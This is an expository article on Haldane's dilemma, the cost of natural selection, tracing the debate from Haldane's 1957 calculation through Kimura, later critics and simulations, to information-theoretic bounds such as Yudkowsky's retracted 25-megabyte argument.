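# Haldane's dilemma: the cost of natural selection and arguments about the speed of optimization

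## What did Haldane calculate in 1957?

Haldane's dilemma is the argument that natural selection has a limited speed because each genetic change it spreads through a species requires many deaths. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane made the argument in 1957 and estimated that selection replaces one gene variant with another about once every 300 generations. The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen named the dilemma in 1963. Biologists have disputed the estimate ever since, and some researchers have tried to measure selection in bits of information instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, later used limits on the speed of selection, though not Haldane's own result, to contrast evolution with intelligence.

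A gene is the basic unit of inheritance. Members of a species may carry different versions of the DNA sequence at the same place in the genome, or locus. The *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* of the US National Human Genome Research Institute defines these versions as alleles, which are also called gene variants. A haploid organism, such as a bacterium, has one set of chromosomes and so one variant at each locus. Humans and most other animals are diploid, with two sets, one from each parent. An individual's genotype is the combination of variants it carries. Its fitness is its expected number of offspring, usually relative to that of another genotype.

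A variant that improves survival or reproduction tends to grow as a share of the population. The selection coefficient, s, measures its advantage. At s = 0.01, if equal numbers start with and without the variant, 99 individuals without it survive for every 100 with it. A substitution, or sweep, is the rise of a variant from rarity until the whole population carries it. In sexual species, recombination happens during the sweep. Paired chromosomes exchange stretches of DNA as eggs and sperm form, so variants from two grandparents can end up on one chromosome.

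### The breeder's problem

Haldane began *The cost of natural selection* (1957; reprinted in his *Selected Genetic Papers*, 1990) with farm animals. A cattle breeder wants several qualities in a herd, and perhaps one cow in a hundred has them all. But cows have few calves, so a breeder who kept only the best cows could not maintain the herd. In practice the breeder cannot discard even half of the females, so selecting strongly for one quality limits selection for the others.

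The same arithmetic applies to wild species. The pale form of the peppered moth was hard to see on lichen-covered trees until smoke from English industry killed the lichen and blackened the bark. Birds then ate the pale moths, and a dark variant spread. The biologist H. B. D. Kettlewell had shown that the frequency of the more conspicuous form could halve in a single day. Haldane supposed that the change had also put ten other independently inherited characters under equally strong selection. Only one in 1,024 of the original type (a half multiplied by itself ten times) would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out. It could well have survived ten such episodes if they had occurred in ten different centuries.

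### The deaths behind one substitution

Haldane's model starts with a variant that does some harm. Mutation keeps producing it, but selection keeps it rare. Then the environment changes, through smoke pollution, a new predator or a move to a new habitat, and the variant becomes useful. Until it has spread, some individuals die who would have lived if they had carried it. These are called selective deaths. Haldane also counted births lost to lower fertility as deaths, because they have the same effect on the next generation.

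In a haploid population of constant size N, a share p carries the favoured variant. The other (1 − p)N individuals each run an extra risk s of dying before they reproduce, so there are s(1 − p)N selective deaths per generation. When s is small, these deaths raise p by about s·p(1 − p) per generation. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) restates the derivation in this notation.

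The cost of selection, D, is the number of selective deaths over the whole sweep, divided by N. To get it, one adds up s(1 − p) over all the generations, which for slow change amounts to an integral over time. Dividing by the rate at which p grows turns this into an integral over p, from the initial frequency p0 up to 1:

D = ∫ s(1 − p) dt = ∫ [s(1 − p) / s·p(1 − p)] dp = ∫ dp/p = −ln(p0)

The total number of deaths required for a variant to spread through a population depends only on how rare the variant is at the start, because the selection coefficient cancels out. Stronger selection kills more individuals in each generation but completes the sweep in proportionately fewer generations.

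Haldane took a starting frequency of about 1 in 10,000, which he considered typical of human traits that are disadvantageous but not lethal. That gives D = 9.2, so a population of one million would suffer 9.2 million selective deaths over the sweep, whether s was 0.01 or 0.001. About 8.5 million of those deaths would occur before the variant reached half the population. D grows only with the logarithm of the variant's initial rarity, so it is not very sensitive to the starting frequency. It is 4.6 for a variant that starts at 1% and 13.8 for one that starts at one in a million.

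The cancellation is approximate and fails when selection is very strong. If every individual without the variant died at once, the sweep would take one generation and the cost would be about one population's worth of deaths. Haldane (1960), in *More precise expressions for the cost of natural selection*, calculated a reduction in this cost of nearly 30% when one genotype is twice as fit as the other.

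D is larger for diploids. If one copy of the variant gives half the benefit of two (geneticists call this no dominance), D is −2 ln(p0), or 18.4 for a starting frequency of 1 in 10,000. Most of Haldane's diploid examples start at 1 in 20,000, because if a single copy is enough to produce a trait, a trait that shows in 1 in 10,000 individuals needs only 1 gene copy in 20,000 to be the variant.

| Effect of the favoured variant | Initial frequency | Cost D |
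|---|---|---|
| Haploid | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| Diploid, one copy as good as two | 1 in 20,000 | 9.9 |
| Diploid, one copy gives half the benefit | 1 in 20,000 | 19.8 |
| Diploid, one copy gives a tenth of the benefit | 1 in 20,000 | 79 |
| Diploid, one copy gives no benefit | 1 in 100 | 105 |

The costs in the last two rows are high because a variant of this kind helps mainly individuals who inherit it from both parents, and hardly anyone does while it is rare. Nearly the whole population is then less fit than a handful of individuals, and the resulting deaths do little to raise the variant's frequency. Haldane thought that most substitutions had a cost of 10 or 20 times the population size, and that few had a cost of 100 times. He settled on an average of 30 to allow for the occasional high-cost substitution. The range comes from his equations, but the average also depends on a guess about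 how common each kind of variant is.

### From cost to speed

To turn a cost into a speed, Haldane needed to know how much selection a species undergoes in one generation. He measured this as selection intensity, I = ln(s0/S), where s0 is the proportion of the best genotype that survives and S is the proportion of the whole population that survives. (The symbol s0 is unrelated to the selection coefficient.) The measure also works for visible traits such as birth weight. About 95.5% of the babies born in one London district survived birth and the first month, compared with 98.5% of those in the best weight range, so I is about 0.03. When I is this small, it nearly equals the proportion of the population that dies because of selection.

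If substitutions finish at an average rate of one every n generations, across any number of loci, and each requires 30N selective deaths, then an average of 30N/n selective deaths must occur per generation. Haldane treated the loci as independent, so their effects on survival multiply. If the first locus lowers survival by a small fraction d1, the second by d2 and so on, average fitness relative to the best genotype is (1 − d1)(1 − d2)…, or roughly e raised to the power −(d1 + d2 + …). The sum d1 + d2 + … is the intensity of selection, I, and equals 30/n, so n = 30/I.

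If a species moves into an environment where it reproduces half as well as it will after adapting, Haldane calculated that I = ln 2 = 0.69 and n = 43, or one substitution every 43 generations. He considered this fairly intense selection, about as strong as in the peppered moth, and doubted that it had been common. He thought n = 300 more probable, which corresponds to I = 0.1 and an average fitness about 90% of the best. At one substitution every 7.5 generations, I would be 4 and average fitness about 2% of the best, which he considered hardly compatible with survival.

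The figure of 300 therefore depends on the 10%, which was a judgement. Haldane introduced it with the words "I think" and gave no measurement to support it. He had collected the available measurements in a 1954 article, *The Measurement of Natural Selection*. Deaths of newborn babies according to weight gave an intensity of 0.024. Ducks' eggs gave about 0.10 in one breed and 0.028 in another, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. Snails from an old German forest gave about 0.12, snails from the citadel of Brescia showed no sign of selection, and a laboratory population of fruit flies gave about 0.09. Haldane ended the article by admitting, "We know very little about their intensity", referring to selection on both visible traits and genotypes.

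Ten per cent is a fair reading of the upper end of those numbers, but they are an odd basis for a speed limit. In every case selection removed extremes, such as very light and very heavy babies, which mostly keeps a population as it is. Most of the studies also covered only one trait during one part of life. All of them measured how much selection was happening, not how much a species could tolerate. Haldane himself had calculated a much larger figure in 1924, when he used the spread of the dark peppered moth to estimate that its carriers had an advantage of about 50%. He explained in *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics* that he had not stressed this result in 1932 because he thought such intense selection was too unusual to matter for evolution.

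As Matheson and colleagues point out, later researchers largely accepted the 10% without challenge. Because n varies inversely with I, an intensity of 20% would halve the spacing to 150 generations, and 1% would stretch it to 3,000. n is also proportional to the average cost, so if Haldane had used 10 instead of 30, his 10% intensity would have given 100 generations.

Haldane also knew that selective deaths do not always weaken a species. Where crowding, disease or food shortage limits its numbers, a moderate loss of reproductive capacity has little effect on population size. At the margins of its range, where cold or salinity sets the limit, the species needs all its reproductive capacity, and the same loss can make it disappear from the area unless migrants keep arriving.

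### How long a sweep lasts and how often one finishes

Haldane derived an average of 300 generations between one completed substitution and the next. This figure is easy to misread as the time a variant takes to spread, because his summary describes it as the "mean time taken for each gene substitution".

Unlike the cost, the duration of a single sweep depends heavily on s. Haldane (1924), in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, calculated that at s = 0.001 a variant needs 9,184 generations to go from 1% to 99% of a population that does not mix its genes sexually. Under random mating, a fully dominant or fully recessive variant needs 16,582 generations. Selection ten times as strong takes about a tenth of the time.

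Sweeps this long have to overlap if one is to finish every 300 generations. Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, gives the duration for a new variant in a haploid population as 2 ln(N)/s generations. For a population of one million and s = 0.01, this is about 2,800 generations, so a spacing of 300 would mean roughly nine sweeps at once. Stephan estimates that in fruit flies, selected substitutions could arise at about 20 other sites on a chromosome before the first one is complete. Haldane's limit still applies to overlapping sweeps, because nine simultaneous sweeps require nine sets of selective deaths in the same generation, and I includes all of these deaths.

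Haldane doubted that a species could reduce the deaths needed for selection by selecting several variants together, because those deaths depend on the logarithm of the starting frequency. Imagine bacteria in which three variants, each present in one cell in 10,000, all become useful. In a population of 10¹², perhaps one cell has all three. Its descendants can take over, possibly faster than the three variants would have done one after another. But that cell's starting frequency is 1 in 10¹², and −ln(10⁻¹²) is 27.6, three times the 9.2 for a single variant. Selecting the variants together therefore requires as many deaths as selecting them separately. Haldane applied the same reasoning to inversions, which are flipped stretches of chromosome that keep neighbouring variants together.

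### The fossil record and the exceptions

Haldane checked his calculation against the time that new species take to form. He did not know at how many loci two related species differ. The characters that taxonomists use might depend on as few as twenty substitutions, but he suspected many more, partly because of evidence from sweet peas. Mutants that had appeared in the eighteenth or early nineteenth century were about as viable as normal plants, while many of the more recent ones were weaker. He inferred that breeders had gradually selected other genes that made up for the harm. Such substitutions may have barely detectable effects, but because s cancels, each requires as many deaths as one with a striking effect.

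If two species differ at 1,000 loci, and one substitution finishes every 300 generations, the difference takes at least 300,000 generations to build up. The geologist Frederick Zeuner had concluded that a new mammal species needs about 500,000 years, and Haldane put the average life of a vertebrate species at perhaps a million. He called the agreement satisfactory, but it is loose. The 1,000 loci were a supposition, and Haldane thought that closely related species might differ at several thousand. His result is also in generations, while the fossil estimates are in years. For a mammal that breeds at four years old, 300,000 generations take 1.2 million years.

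Haldane allowed one large exception, for organisms such as the first vertebrates on land or the first colonists of an island. They may survive despite being very badly adapted, because they have no competitors and perhaps no predators and few parasites. Selection could then be intense enough to cut their capacity for increase to a tenth of that of their adapted descendants. In his formula that is an intensity of 2.3, or one substitution every 13 generations. He thought such episodes had been important in evolution but were probably exceptional.

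Haldane ended the 1957 article by warning that his conclusions "will probably need drastic revision", but he was convinced that quantitative arguments of this kind should be part of all future discussions of evolution. Seven years later, in *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics*, he still held that the cost of selection was one of the factors that determine the speed of evolution, "perhaps the main one". By then some biologists had accepted the idea and others had criticized it. He added that if the idea was false, proving it false would probably bring biologists closer to the truth.

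## How well has Haldane's limit survived criticism?

Haldane saw no conflict between his limit and the fossil record. Van Valen later called the limit a dilemma, and it came to look like a real one when biologists began comparing the proteins of different species and found more changes than selection seemed able to make.

### Kimura's use of the limit

In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura accepted Haldane's limit as a premise in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*. Bergstrom and Lachmann describe in *Origins of the Neutral Theory* how most biologists at the time attributed nearly all evolutionary change to selection. Kimura started from proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Comparisons of haemoglobin and two other proteins between species suggested that a chain of 100 amino acids changes by one amino acid about every 28 million years.

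That is slow for one protein, but the genome is large. Three base pairs of DNA encode each amino acid, so a chain of 100 takes up 300 base pairs. Kimura put the mammalian genome at 4 billion base pairs, enough for about 13 million such chains. Some changes to DNA leave the amino acid as it was, so he counted 1.2 base-pair changes for every amino-acid change:

28,000,000 years ÷ (4,000,000,000 / 300) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.8 years

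Mammals would therefore complete one base-pair substitution about every two years. If a generation lasts four years, substitutions would be half a generation apart, and Haldane's average cost of 30 would imply a selection intensity of 60. Average fitness would then be e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, times that of the best genotype. Kimura concluded that no mammal could tolerate this, and that selection could not have caused most of the substitutions.

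He proposed instead that most of them are neutral or nearly so, making almost no difference to survival or reproduction. A neutral variant can still spread through a population without selective deaths, by random genetic drift, the chance variation in which individuals leave offspring. If a population has N copies of a gene and each copy has a chance u of a neutral mutation per generation, then Nu new variants appear per generation. Each has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, so the substitution rate is Nu × 1/N = u, whatever the size of the population. His proposal became the neutral theory of molecular evolution.

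Kimura made a large error by applying the rate for proteins to the whole genome, only a small part of which encodes proteins. Jack King and Thomas Jukes pointed this out in 1969, according to de Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues in *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate*. Kern and Hahn, in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* (2018), put the coding part at about 30 million base pairs even in the largest genomes. With that number, Kimura's data give one amino-acid change every 280 years, or every 70 generations if a generation lasts four years.

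Kern and Hahn write that this correction alone removes the conflict with Haldane, but they give his limit as 300 years when it is 300 generations, so a gap of about fourfold remains. Adjusting Haldane's guesses could close a gap this small. For example, a selection intensity of 0.43 instead of 0.1 would allow one substitution every 70 generations.

Geneticists can now also estimate how many protein changes selection caused. The usual method, the McDonald–Kreitman test, compares the ratio of amino-acid to silent differences between two species with the same ratio for variation within one of them. If all the changes were neutral, the two ratios should match. An excess of amino-acid differences between species suggests that selection spread some of them. Kern and Hahn report estimates from such tests that selection caused about 50% of amino-acid substitutions in fruit flies. The overall estimate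 for humans is close to zero, although many human genes that interact with pathogens show strong signs of selection. Matheson and colleagues cite further high estimates, some as recent as 2024, but warn that some counts may include neutral variants that spread only because they were next to a favoured one on the chromosome.

Kimura had argued from the limit that adaptive change must be rare. Where adaptive change is common, that argument is weaker and the limit itself is in doubt. The neutral theory could still be true without the limit. The biologist John Maynard Smith wrote in 1968 that Kimura's conclusion might be true but did not follow from the cost of selection. De Jong and colleagues agree, and add that for many species biologists generally accept that DNA as a whole evolves neutrally and argue mainly about proteins. Kern and Hahn think the data overwhelmingly contradict the theory,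 but Jensen (2019) and co-authors disputed this. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, still calls the balance between selection and chance arguably the central issue of the field.

Creationists such as Walter ReMine have cited the dilemma to argue that the human line could have gained at most 1,667 beneficial substitutions since its common ancestor with chimpanzees, and that this is too few to make a human. Neutral substitutions do not count towards that cap. The Panda's Thumb's *Haldane's non-dilemma* cites a comparison of 13,888 genes that found positive selection on the human line in only 154 of them, which would mean about 240 if the same share holds for all genes. There is therefore no sign that human evolution broke even Haldane's limit.

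### Did Haldane count the deaths correctly?

The mathematician William Feller argued in 1966 and 1967 that the cost of a single sweep could be much lower than Haldane had calculated, because Haldane ignored the changes in population size that selection causes. Kimura and Crow (1969), in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, replied that Haldane was interested in the proportions of variants, not their absolute numbers. Feller had given the favoured type a constant fertility, and such a population never settles at a stable size unless each parent leaves exactly one offspring. In nature, food, space and competitors hold numbers fairly steady whichever variant is common.

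Kimura and Crow then tried three models of population size. In the first, the total stays constant. In the second, it grows as the fitter type takes over. In the third, the favoured variant helps its carriers tolerate crowding. In all three, the variant's share grows at a rate of s·p(1 − p), exactly or very nearly, so the cost remains −ln(p0).

They also worked out several corrections, most of them small. Many favoured variants die out by chance while still rare, which wastes the selective deaths that went into them. This raises the cost by about 1, for example from 9.2 to 10.2. If a variant turns from harmful to useful gradually over 20,000 generations rather than all at once, the cost falls from 13.8 to 11.3 in their example. The starting frequency matters much more. The cost is only 2.3 for a variant that one individual in ten already carries, so evolution that mostly shifts the frequencies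 of common variants has a far lower cost than Haldane supposed.

Haldane's formula for one sweep held up well under this criticism, but his 10% figure for the intensity of selection did not, because Kimura and Crow admitted that nobody could tell how realistic it was for most organisms.

### One death can count towards many substitutions

Haldane added up the costs of different sweeps because he assumed that each locus affects survival independently. John Sved and Maynard Smith both challenged this assumption in 1968. They considered truncation selection, in which all individuals above a certain fitness rank reproduce and none below it do.

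Suppose a haploid population has 100 loci, and half the individuals carry the favoured variant at each locus. The average individual then has 50 favoured variants, with a standard deviation of 5. Half the population dies each generation. If the loci act independently, each lowers average survival by about 0.7%, and the favoured variant at each locus rises in frequency by about 0.35 percentage points. If instead the half with the fewest favoured variants dies, the survivors have 54 on average, so the rise at each locus is 4 percentage points. The same number of individuals die in both cases, but selection works more than ten times as fast in the second because those who die tend to lack several favoured variants at once.

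It is hard to say how closely nature resembles this. Competition for a fixed number of nesting sites might come near it, since an animal's success depends on how it ranks against its rivals, but surviving a hard frost does not depend on rank. Maynard Smith also assumed that the surviving half could always restore the population to full size. Matheson and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear how much of the extra speed comes from the way the variants combine and how much from the unlimited capacity to reproduce.

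Variants can also combine in ways that make selection slower. Kimura and Crow calculated the cost for two variants that each start at a frequency of 0.1%. If the variants act independently, the total is 13.8. If neither is useful without the other, the total is about 1,006, because hardly any individuals have both while they are rare. Kimura and Crow thought interactions this strong were uncommon, and that such variants would probably start at higher frequencies.

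### The best genotype does not exist

Haldane's selection intensity compares average survival with that of the best genotype, which in his calculation carries every favoured variant. In the example with 100 loci, such an individual would occur about once in 10³⁰ births. Warren Ewens argued in 1970 that average survival should instead be compared with that of the fittest individual a real population is likely to contain.

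His correction starts from the variance in fitness. A variant with advantage s adds s²p(1 − p) to the variance while its frequency is p. Because p rises by s·p(1 − p) per generation, these contributions add up to about s over a whole sweep. If one sweep finishes every n generations, the average variance at any time is s/n and the standard deviation is √(s/n). In a population of one million, the fittest individual should be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. Ewens kept Haldane's 10% but applied it to the gap between this individual and the average:

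4.9√(s/n) = 0.1

With s = 0.01, this gives n = 0.01 × (4.9/0.1)², or about 24 generations. The selection coefficient no longer cancels, and with s = 0.001 the spacing falls to 2.4 generations.

Part of the drop from 300 generations to 24 comes from using a lower cost. Haldane's 300 rests on his average cost of 30, but for a simple haploid sweep with a cost of 9.2, his own method gives 92 generations. Correcting for the missing genotype therefore loosens the limit about fourfold at s = 0.01. That still removes most of the reason for alarm, because dozens of sweeps can run at the same time without any living individual being implausibly fitter than the rest.

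### The limit from fertility

Ewens changed the conversion from cost to speed, but a sweep still needs its selective deaths, and a population has only so many offspring to lose. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein separately built a limit on this in 1971. In their models each of N adults has k offspring. N of these must survive to keep the population constant, which leaves a reproductive excess of (k − 1)N. Average survival cannot fall below 1/k. Haldane's costs reduce average survival to e raised to the power −D/n, and setting this equal to 1/k gives

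n = −ln(p0) / ln(k)

For a variant that starts at 1 in 10,000, k = 1.1 gives a spacing of 97 generations. This is close to the 92 from Haldane's method, because a k of 1.1 is nearly the same assumption as his 10%. With k = 2, the spacing is 13 generations. k counts only the young that survive accidents and other non-genetic causes of death, so a fish that lays thousands of eggs may still have a low k.

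Thirteen generations is also about how long one variant would take to go from 1 in 10,000 to the whole population if its carriers doubled in number every generation. A variant can't spread faster than its carriers can breed, but the formula also applies the same number to the spacing between sweeps, which holds only if loci affect survival independently. With truncation selection, sweeps could follow each other more closely than the formula allows.

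Nei and Felsenstein disagreed about what happens to a population that reaches the limit. Nei assumed a crowded population of constant size, where too little fertility only slows substitution. Kimura and Crow had taken a similar view, adding that a slow species might eventually lose out to a faster-evolving competitor. Felsenstein considered an environment that keeps getting worse, and took k to be the fertility of a sparse population, when reproduction is easiest. A population that cannot adapt fast enough even at that fertility dies out.

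### How many deaths are selective?

All these calculations need an estimate of how much selection a population can sustain. Matheson and colleagues wanted a measurement to compare with Haldane's 10%. They used data from an earlier experiment on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that geneticists often study, in which researchers grew 517 genotypes in eight environments that combined two locations, two levels of watering and two planting densities. In each environment, Matheson and colleagues compared every genotype's survival with that of the best genotype there, and counted the additional deaths as selective.

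The proportion of deaths that were selective ranged from 8.5% to 95%. The highest value came from pots in Madrid that were densely planted and had little water. Matheson and colleagues conclude that Haldane's figure of 10% may have been much too low.

These figures are not quite comparable with Haldane's 10%, because they are shares of the individuals that died, whereas his was a share of all individuals. In his London data on birth weight, selection killed only 3% of all babies but accounted for about two-thirds of the deaths. So even when most deaths are selective, selection is strong only if many individuals die.

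The conditions were also artificial. The plants grew in pots for a single season, with one genotype per pot, and probably faced fewer random dangers than wild plants do. In the low-density pots, the experimenters kept one randomly chosen seedling and removed the rest. Matheson and colleagues say that biologists would need data from more natural conditions and from less fertile species before concluding that the proportion is usually high.

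They also found that no general formula for a speed limit exists once selection acts at more than one stage of life. When an adult tree dies, for example, it leaves a gap in the canopy where saplings can grow, so the population recovers part of the loss. How much it recovers depends on the species and on what limits its numbers. The 1971 formula still holds when selection acts at a single stage.

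### Small populations and linked genes

Nunney (2003) tested the limit in *The cost of natural selection revisited* by simulating populations in an environment that changed at a steady rate. To keep up, a population had to replace the variant at each of one to seven loci every T generations. Nunney looked for the smallest T at which the population reliably survived.

The result depended mostly on how many new mutations arose at each locus per generation. With ten, a population could replace the variants at all seven loci every 40 generations, or about one substitution every six generations. With one, it could replace a single variant every 20 generations. But a population of 10,000 with a typical mutation rate gets only one new mutation per locus every ten generations, and it died out if it had to make substitutions more often than about once every 300 generations. For a population of 5,000,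 the limit was about one every 700 generations. These limits are at least as strict as Haldane's, but they have a different cause, which is that chance keeps eliminating useful variants in small populations while they are rare. Raising the maximum number of offspring per female from 10 to 500 made no consistent difference, which suggests that fertility was not the main constraint.

Nunney assumes hard selection, in which the relative fitness of genotypes does not depend on crowding. Under soft selection, poorly adapted individuals fail only when they compete, so they do well again once numbers fall. The cost of selection then no longer threatens the population's survival. Nunney accepts this but argues that a changing climate or a new predator usually harms the poorly adapted whether or not the population is crowded.

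Another limit comes from the arrangement of genes on chromosomes. Two favourable mutations usually arise in different individuals. If they lie close together on the same chromosome, one tends to displace the other unless recombination combines them first. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated that this interference limits the rate to about one sweep per centimorgan every 200 generations. Recombination separates the two ends of a one-centimorgan stretch of chromosome in about 1% of eggs or sperm. In a genome of 1,000 centimorgans, the limit is five sweeps per generation, 1,500 times Haldane's rate.

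Above that rate, extra mutations or stronger selection speed up adaptation very little, although the speed did keep rising slowly in the simulations. Weissman and Barton's model does not limit the number of offspring, so interference between linked genes would slow adaptation even in a species that could withstand any number of selective deaths.

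## How much genetic information can selection add and preserve?

Haldane and his critics measured selection in deaths and substitutions. Other researchers have measured it in bits, which puts changes at many loci on a single scale. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so specifying one of DNA's four bases takes 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so it could hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

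Much of that sequence may be random. The amount that selection can have shaped depends on how many bits selection adds each generation and how many it can protect from DNA copying errors. Even a slow gain would add up to a large total over a billion years, unless errors erased information as fast as selection added it.

### From deaths to bits

Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, converted Haldane's cost into bits, and he developed the idea in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined the information in an outcome as the negative logarithm of its probability of arising by chance. A neutral variant carried by 1 individual in 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eventually taking over the population. If selection makes the takeover certain, it adds log₂(10,000) = 13.3 bits. In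 a haploid population the cost D of the same sweep is ln(10,000) = 9.2. The two numbers are the same logarithm in different bases, so dividing a cost by ln 2 (0.693) gives bits:

H = Le / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Le

Here H is the information gained per generation and Le is the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses each generation because of ongoing substitutions. Le corresponds to Haldane's selection intensity, I, so his value of 0.1 gives 0.14 bits per generation in a haploid population. In a diploid population where one copy of a variant gives half the benefit of two, the cost doubles but the takeover is just as improbable, so the same intensity gives 0.07 bits.

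Kimura used a load of 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He calculated this load from Haldane's rate of one substitution per 300 generations, using the hypothesis that mutation rates and dominance evolve to minimize the total fitness lost to harmful mutations and substitutions. At 0.29 bits per generation, he estimated, animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. This is within the range of 10⁷ to 10⁹ bits that Walter Elsasser had proposed in 1958 for the information content of a human being, but both estimates were very rough. Kimura's also extrapolates Haldane's preferred rate, so it does not rule out faster selection.

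Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defended an upper limit that he had derived in 1995. If each mating pair has b offspring on average, information cannot increase in the long run by more than about log₂(b/2) bits per generation. That is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. The limit applies to all of a species' traits combined.

Worden counts only information that shows in an organism's body or behaviour. A species gains 1 bit if selection takes it from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if selection halves the spread of body weights around the average. The limit can fail for short periods. For example, moles might lose their eyes but keep the genes for them, and a descendant species might then switch those genes back on. Worden argues that the limit also holds for sexual species, but he concedes that his mathematics is not rigorous.

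### The 25-megabyte argument

Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) combines a limit like Worden's with the error rate of DNA copying to calculate how much information a genome can keep.

He began with a principle that goes back to Haldane's 1937 article and is often summarized as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every carrier disappears after one death, while one that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death. Each new harmful mutation therefore leads to one death on average, and the strength of selection cancels out, as it does in Haldane's cost of substitution. In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them, so every base that matters needs the same amount of selection to protect it, however much it matters.

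Yudkowsky then estimated how much information selection can provide in each generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two reproduce, selection picks one in eight, which is 3 bits. For mammals he assumed about 1 bit, the amount provided when two of four offspring reproduce. Many mammals have more than four offspring, but selection does not reliably pick the fittest of them.

Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million bases per generation. A genome with 10⁸ meaningful bases would therefore acquire about one harmful error each time it was passed on, and Yudkowsky assumed that 1 bit of selection could remove no more than that. At 2 bits per base, 10⁸ bases hold 25 megabytes. He concluded that the information specifying a human must fit within that limit and that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk really is junk.

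The step from one bit to one error is loose, but a commenter on the essay worked out a case in which a bound of this kind is exact. Let m be the error rate per base and G the number of meaningful bases, and suppose that every error is lethal. A share (1 − m)^G of offspring, or roughly e^(−mG), has no errors. If each parent has k offspring, the population can persist only if k·e^(−mG) is at least 1, which means

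G ≤ ln(k) / m

With k = 2 and m = 10⁻⁸, the limit is 69 million bases.

Biologists have reasoned in a similar way. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) describes a traditional limit of about one harmful mutation per generation. Humans acquire 70 to 150 new mutations per generation, so by this reasoning at most 1% of the genome could be essential. Newer models allow a population to sustain several slightly harmful mutations per generation. Estimates for humans range from 2.1 to 10, which raises the limit to about 10% of the genome.

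### Why the simulations disagreed

Yudkowsky tested his argument with a short program, and the results did not confirm the bound. Each pair of parents had four children with randomly recombined genomes, and the fitter half of the population survived. At an error rate of 0.1 per base, he expected selection to maintain 10 correct bases, but it maintained 20.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program to run faster. He simulated 1,000 individuals with 1,000 bases each and varied the error rate, m, from 0.03 to 0.14. The number of correct bases was proportional to 1/m², whereas Yudkowsky's argument implied 1/m. At an error rate of 0.005, the original bound allowed 200 correct bases, but the population kept about 947 of 1,000.

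Another commenter ran the program without sexual reproduction. At error rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the population kept about 6, 12.5 and 27 correct bases, close to the 7, 14 and 28 predicted by the formula for lethal errors with k = 2. The bound was therefore about right for asexual organisms, and it failed for sexual ones because of recombination.

Commenters pointed out that the physicist David MacKay had already analysed this effect in 1999. In MacKay's model a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Truncation selection removes the less fit half of the population in each generation. Recombination keeps reshuffling the errors, so some individuals have many more than others. If a sizeable share of the bases are wrong, the standard deviation is on the order of √G. Removing the worse half lowers the average by 0.8 standard deviations,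 so selection can eliminate roughly √G errors per generation. Copying adds about mG. Ignoring constant factors, the two balance when

mG = √G, or G = 1/m²

At m = 10⁻⁸ this allows 10¹⁶ bases, about three million times the size of the human genome.

A population would not need to carry many errors to reach this balance. If all 3 billion human bases mattered, each copy of the genome would acquire about 30 errors per generation. If the average copy already carries 1,400, the standard deviation is about 37, and removing the worse half lowers the average by 30, which cancels the new errors. A summary of the discussion on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the essay, likewise identifies the flaw as overlooking that a single death can remove many harmful mutations, just as it can count towards many substitutions.

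Natural selection is never this orderly, so 1/m² is a best case. This best case still disproves the 25-megabyte bound as a mathematical claim, because that bound was supposed to hold for any species with 1 bit of selection.

The bound also looks too low compared with real genomes. In the comments, Yudkowsky defined a meaningful base as one that lowers fitness if it changes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that the argument then implies that no organism has more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) reports that selection acts against changes in at least 7% of the human genome. At 2 bits per base, that is about 49 megabytes. This is only twice the bound, and an argument built on round numbers could easily be off by that much, so the simulations are stronger evidence against the bound.

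Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and withdrew his calculation of the bound, but he kept the broader view that evolution has a speed limit and a limit on complexity, for which he cited the biologist George Williams's 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. He still thought that a gain of around one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution, noting that species do not visibly gain thousands of bits per generation and that a dog does not seem more complex than a dinosaur. He also found it hard to explain why humans have fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes if the whole genome could be meaningful. These are reasonable observations about what evolution has done, but they don't establish a maximum. As Wei Dai pointed out, a species might gain information slowly because useful mutations are rare.

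### How one bit can correct many errors

The simulations raised the question of how killing half of a population could correct 30 errors if it supplies only 1 bit. Wei Dai illustrated the problem with a test of M true-or-false questions. Alice knows none of the answers. Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score rises by only half a point, since she would have guessed that answer correctly half the time. He does better to tell her whether more of the answers are "true" or "false", so that she can give the more common answer to every question.

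If the M answers are random, the number of "true" answers has a standard deviation of √M/2, which is the gain that Wei Dai gave. The expected gain is the average distance from an even split, which is slightly smaller, about 0.4√M. On a test of 100 questions, one bit raises Alice's expected score from 50 to about 54.

Counting correct answers separately from bits resolves the puzzle. Alice does not know which of her answers are right, and an answer with a 54% chance of being right carries only about 0.005 bits. A hundred such answers carry 0.46 bits, less than the one bit Bob sent. Yudkowsky suggested that Worden's limit might still hold for this reason, since one bit per generation could be enough to cancel many mutations.

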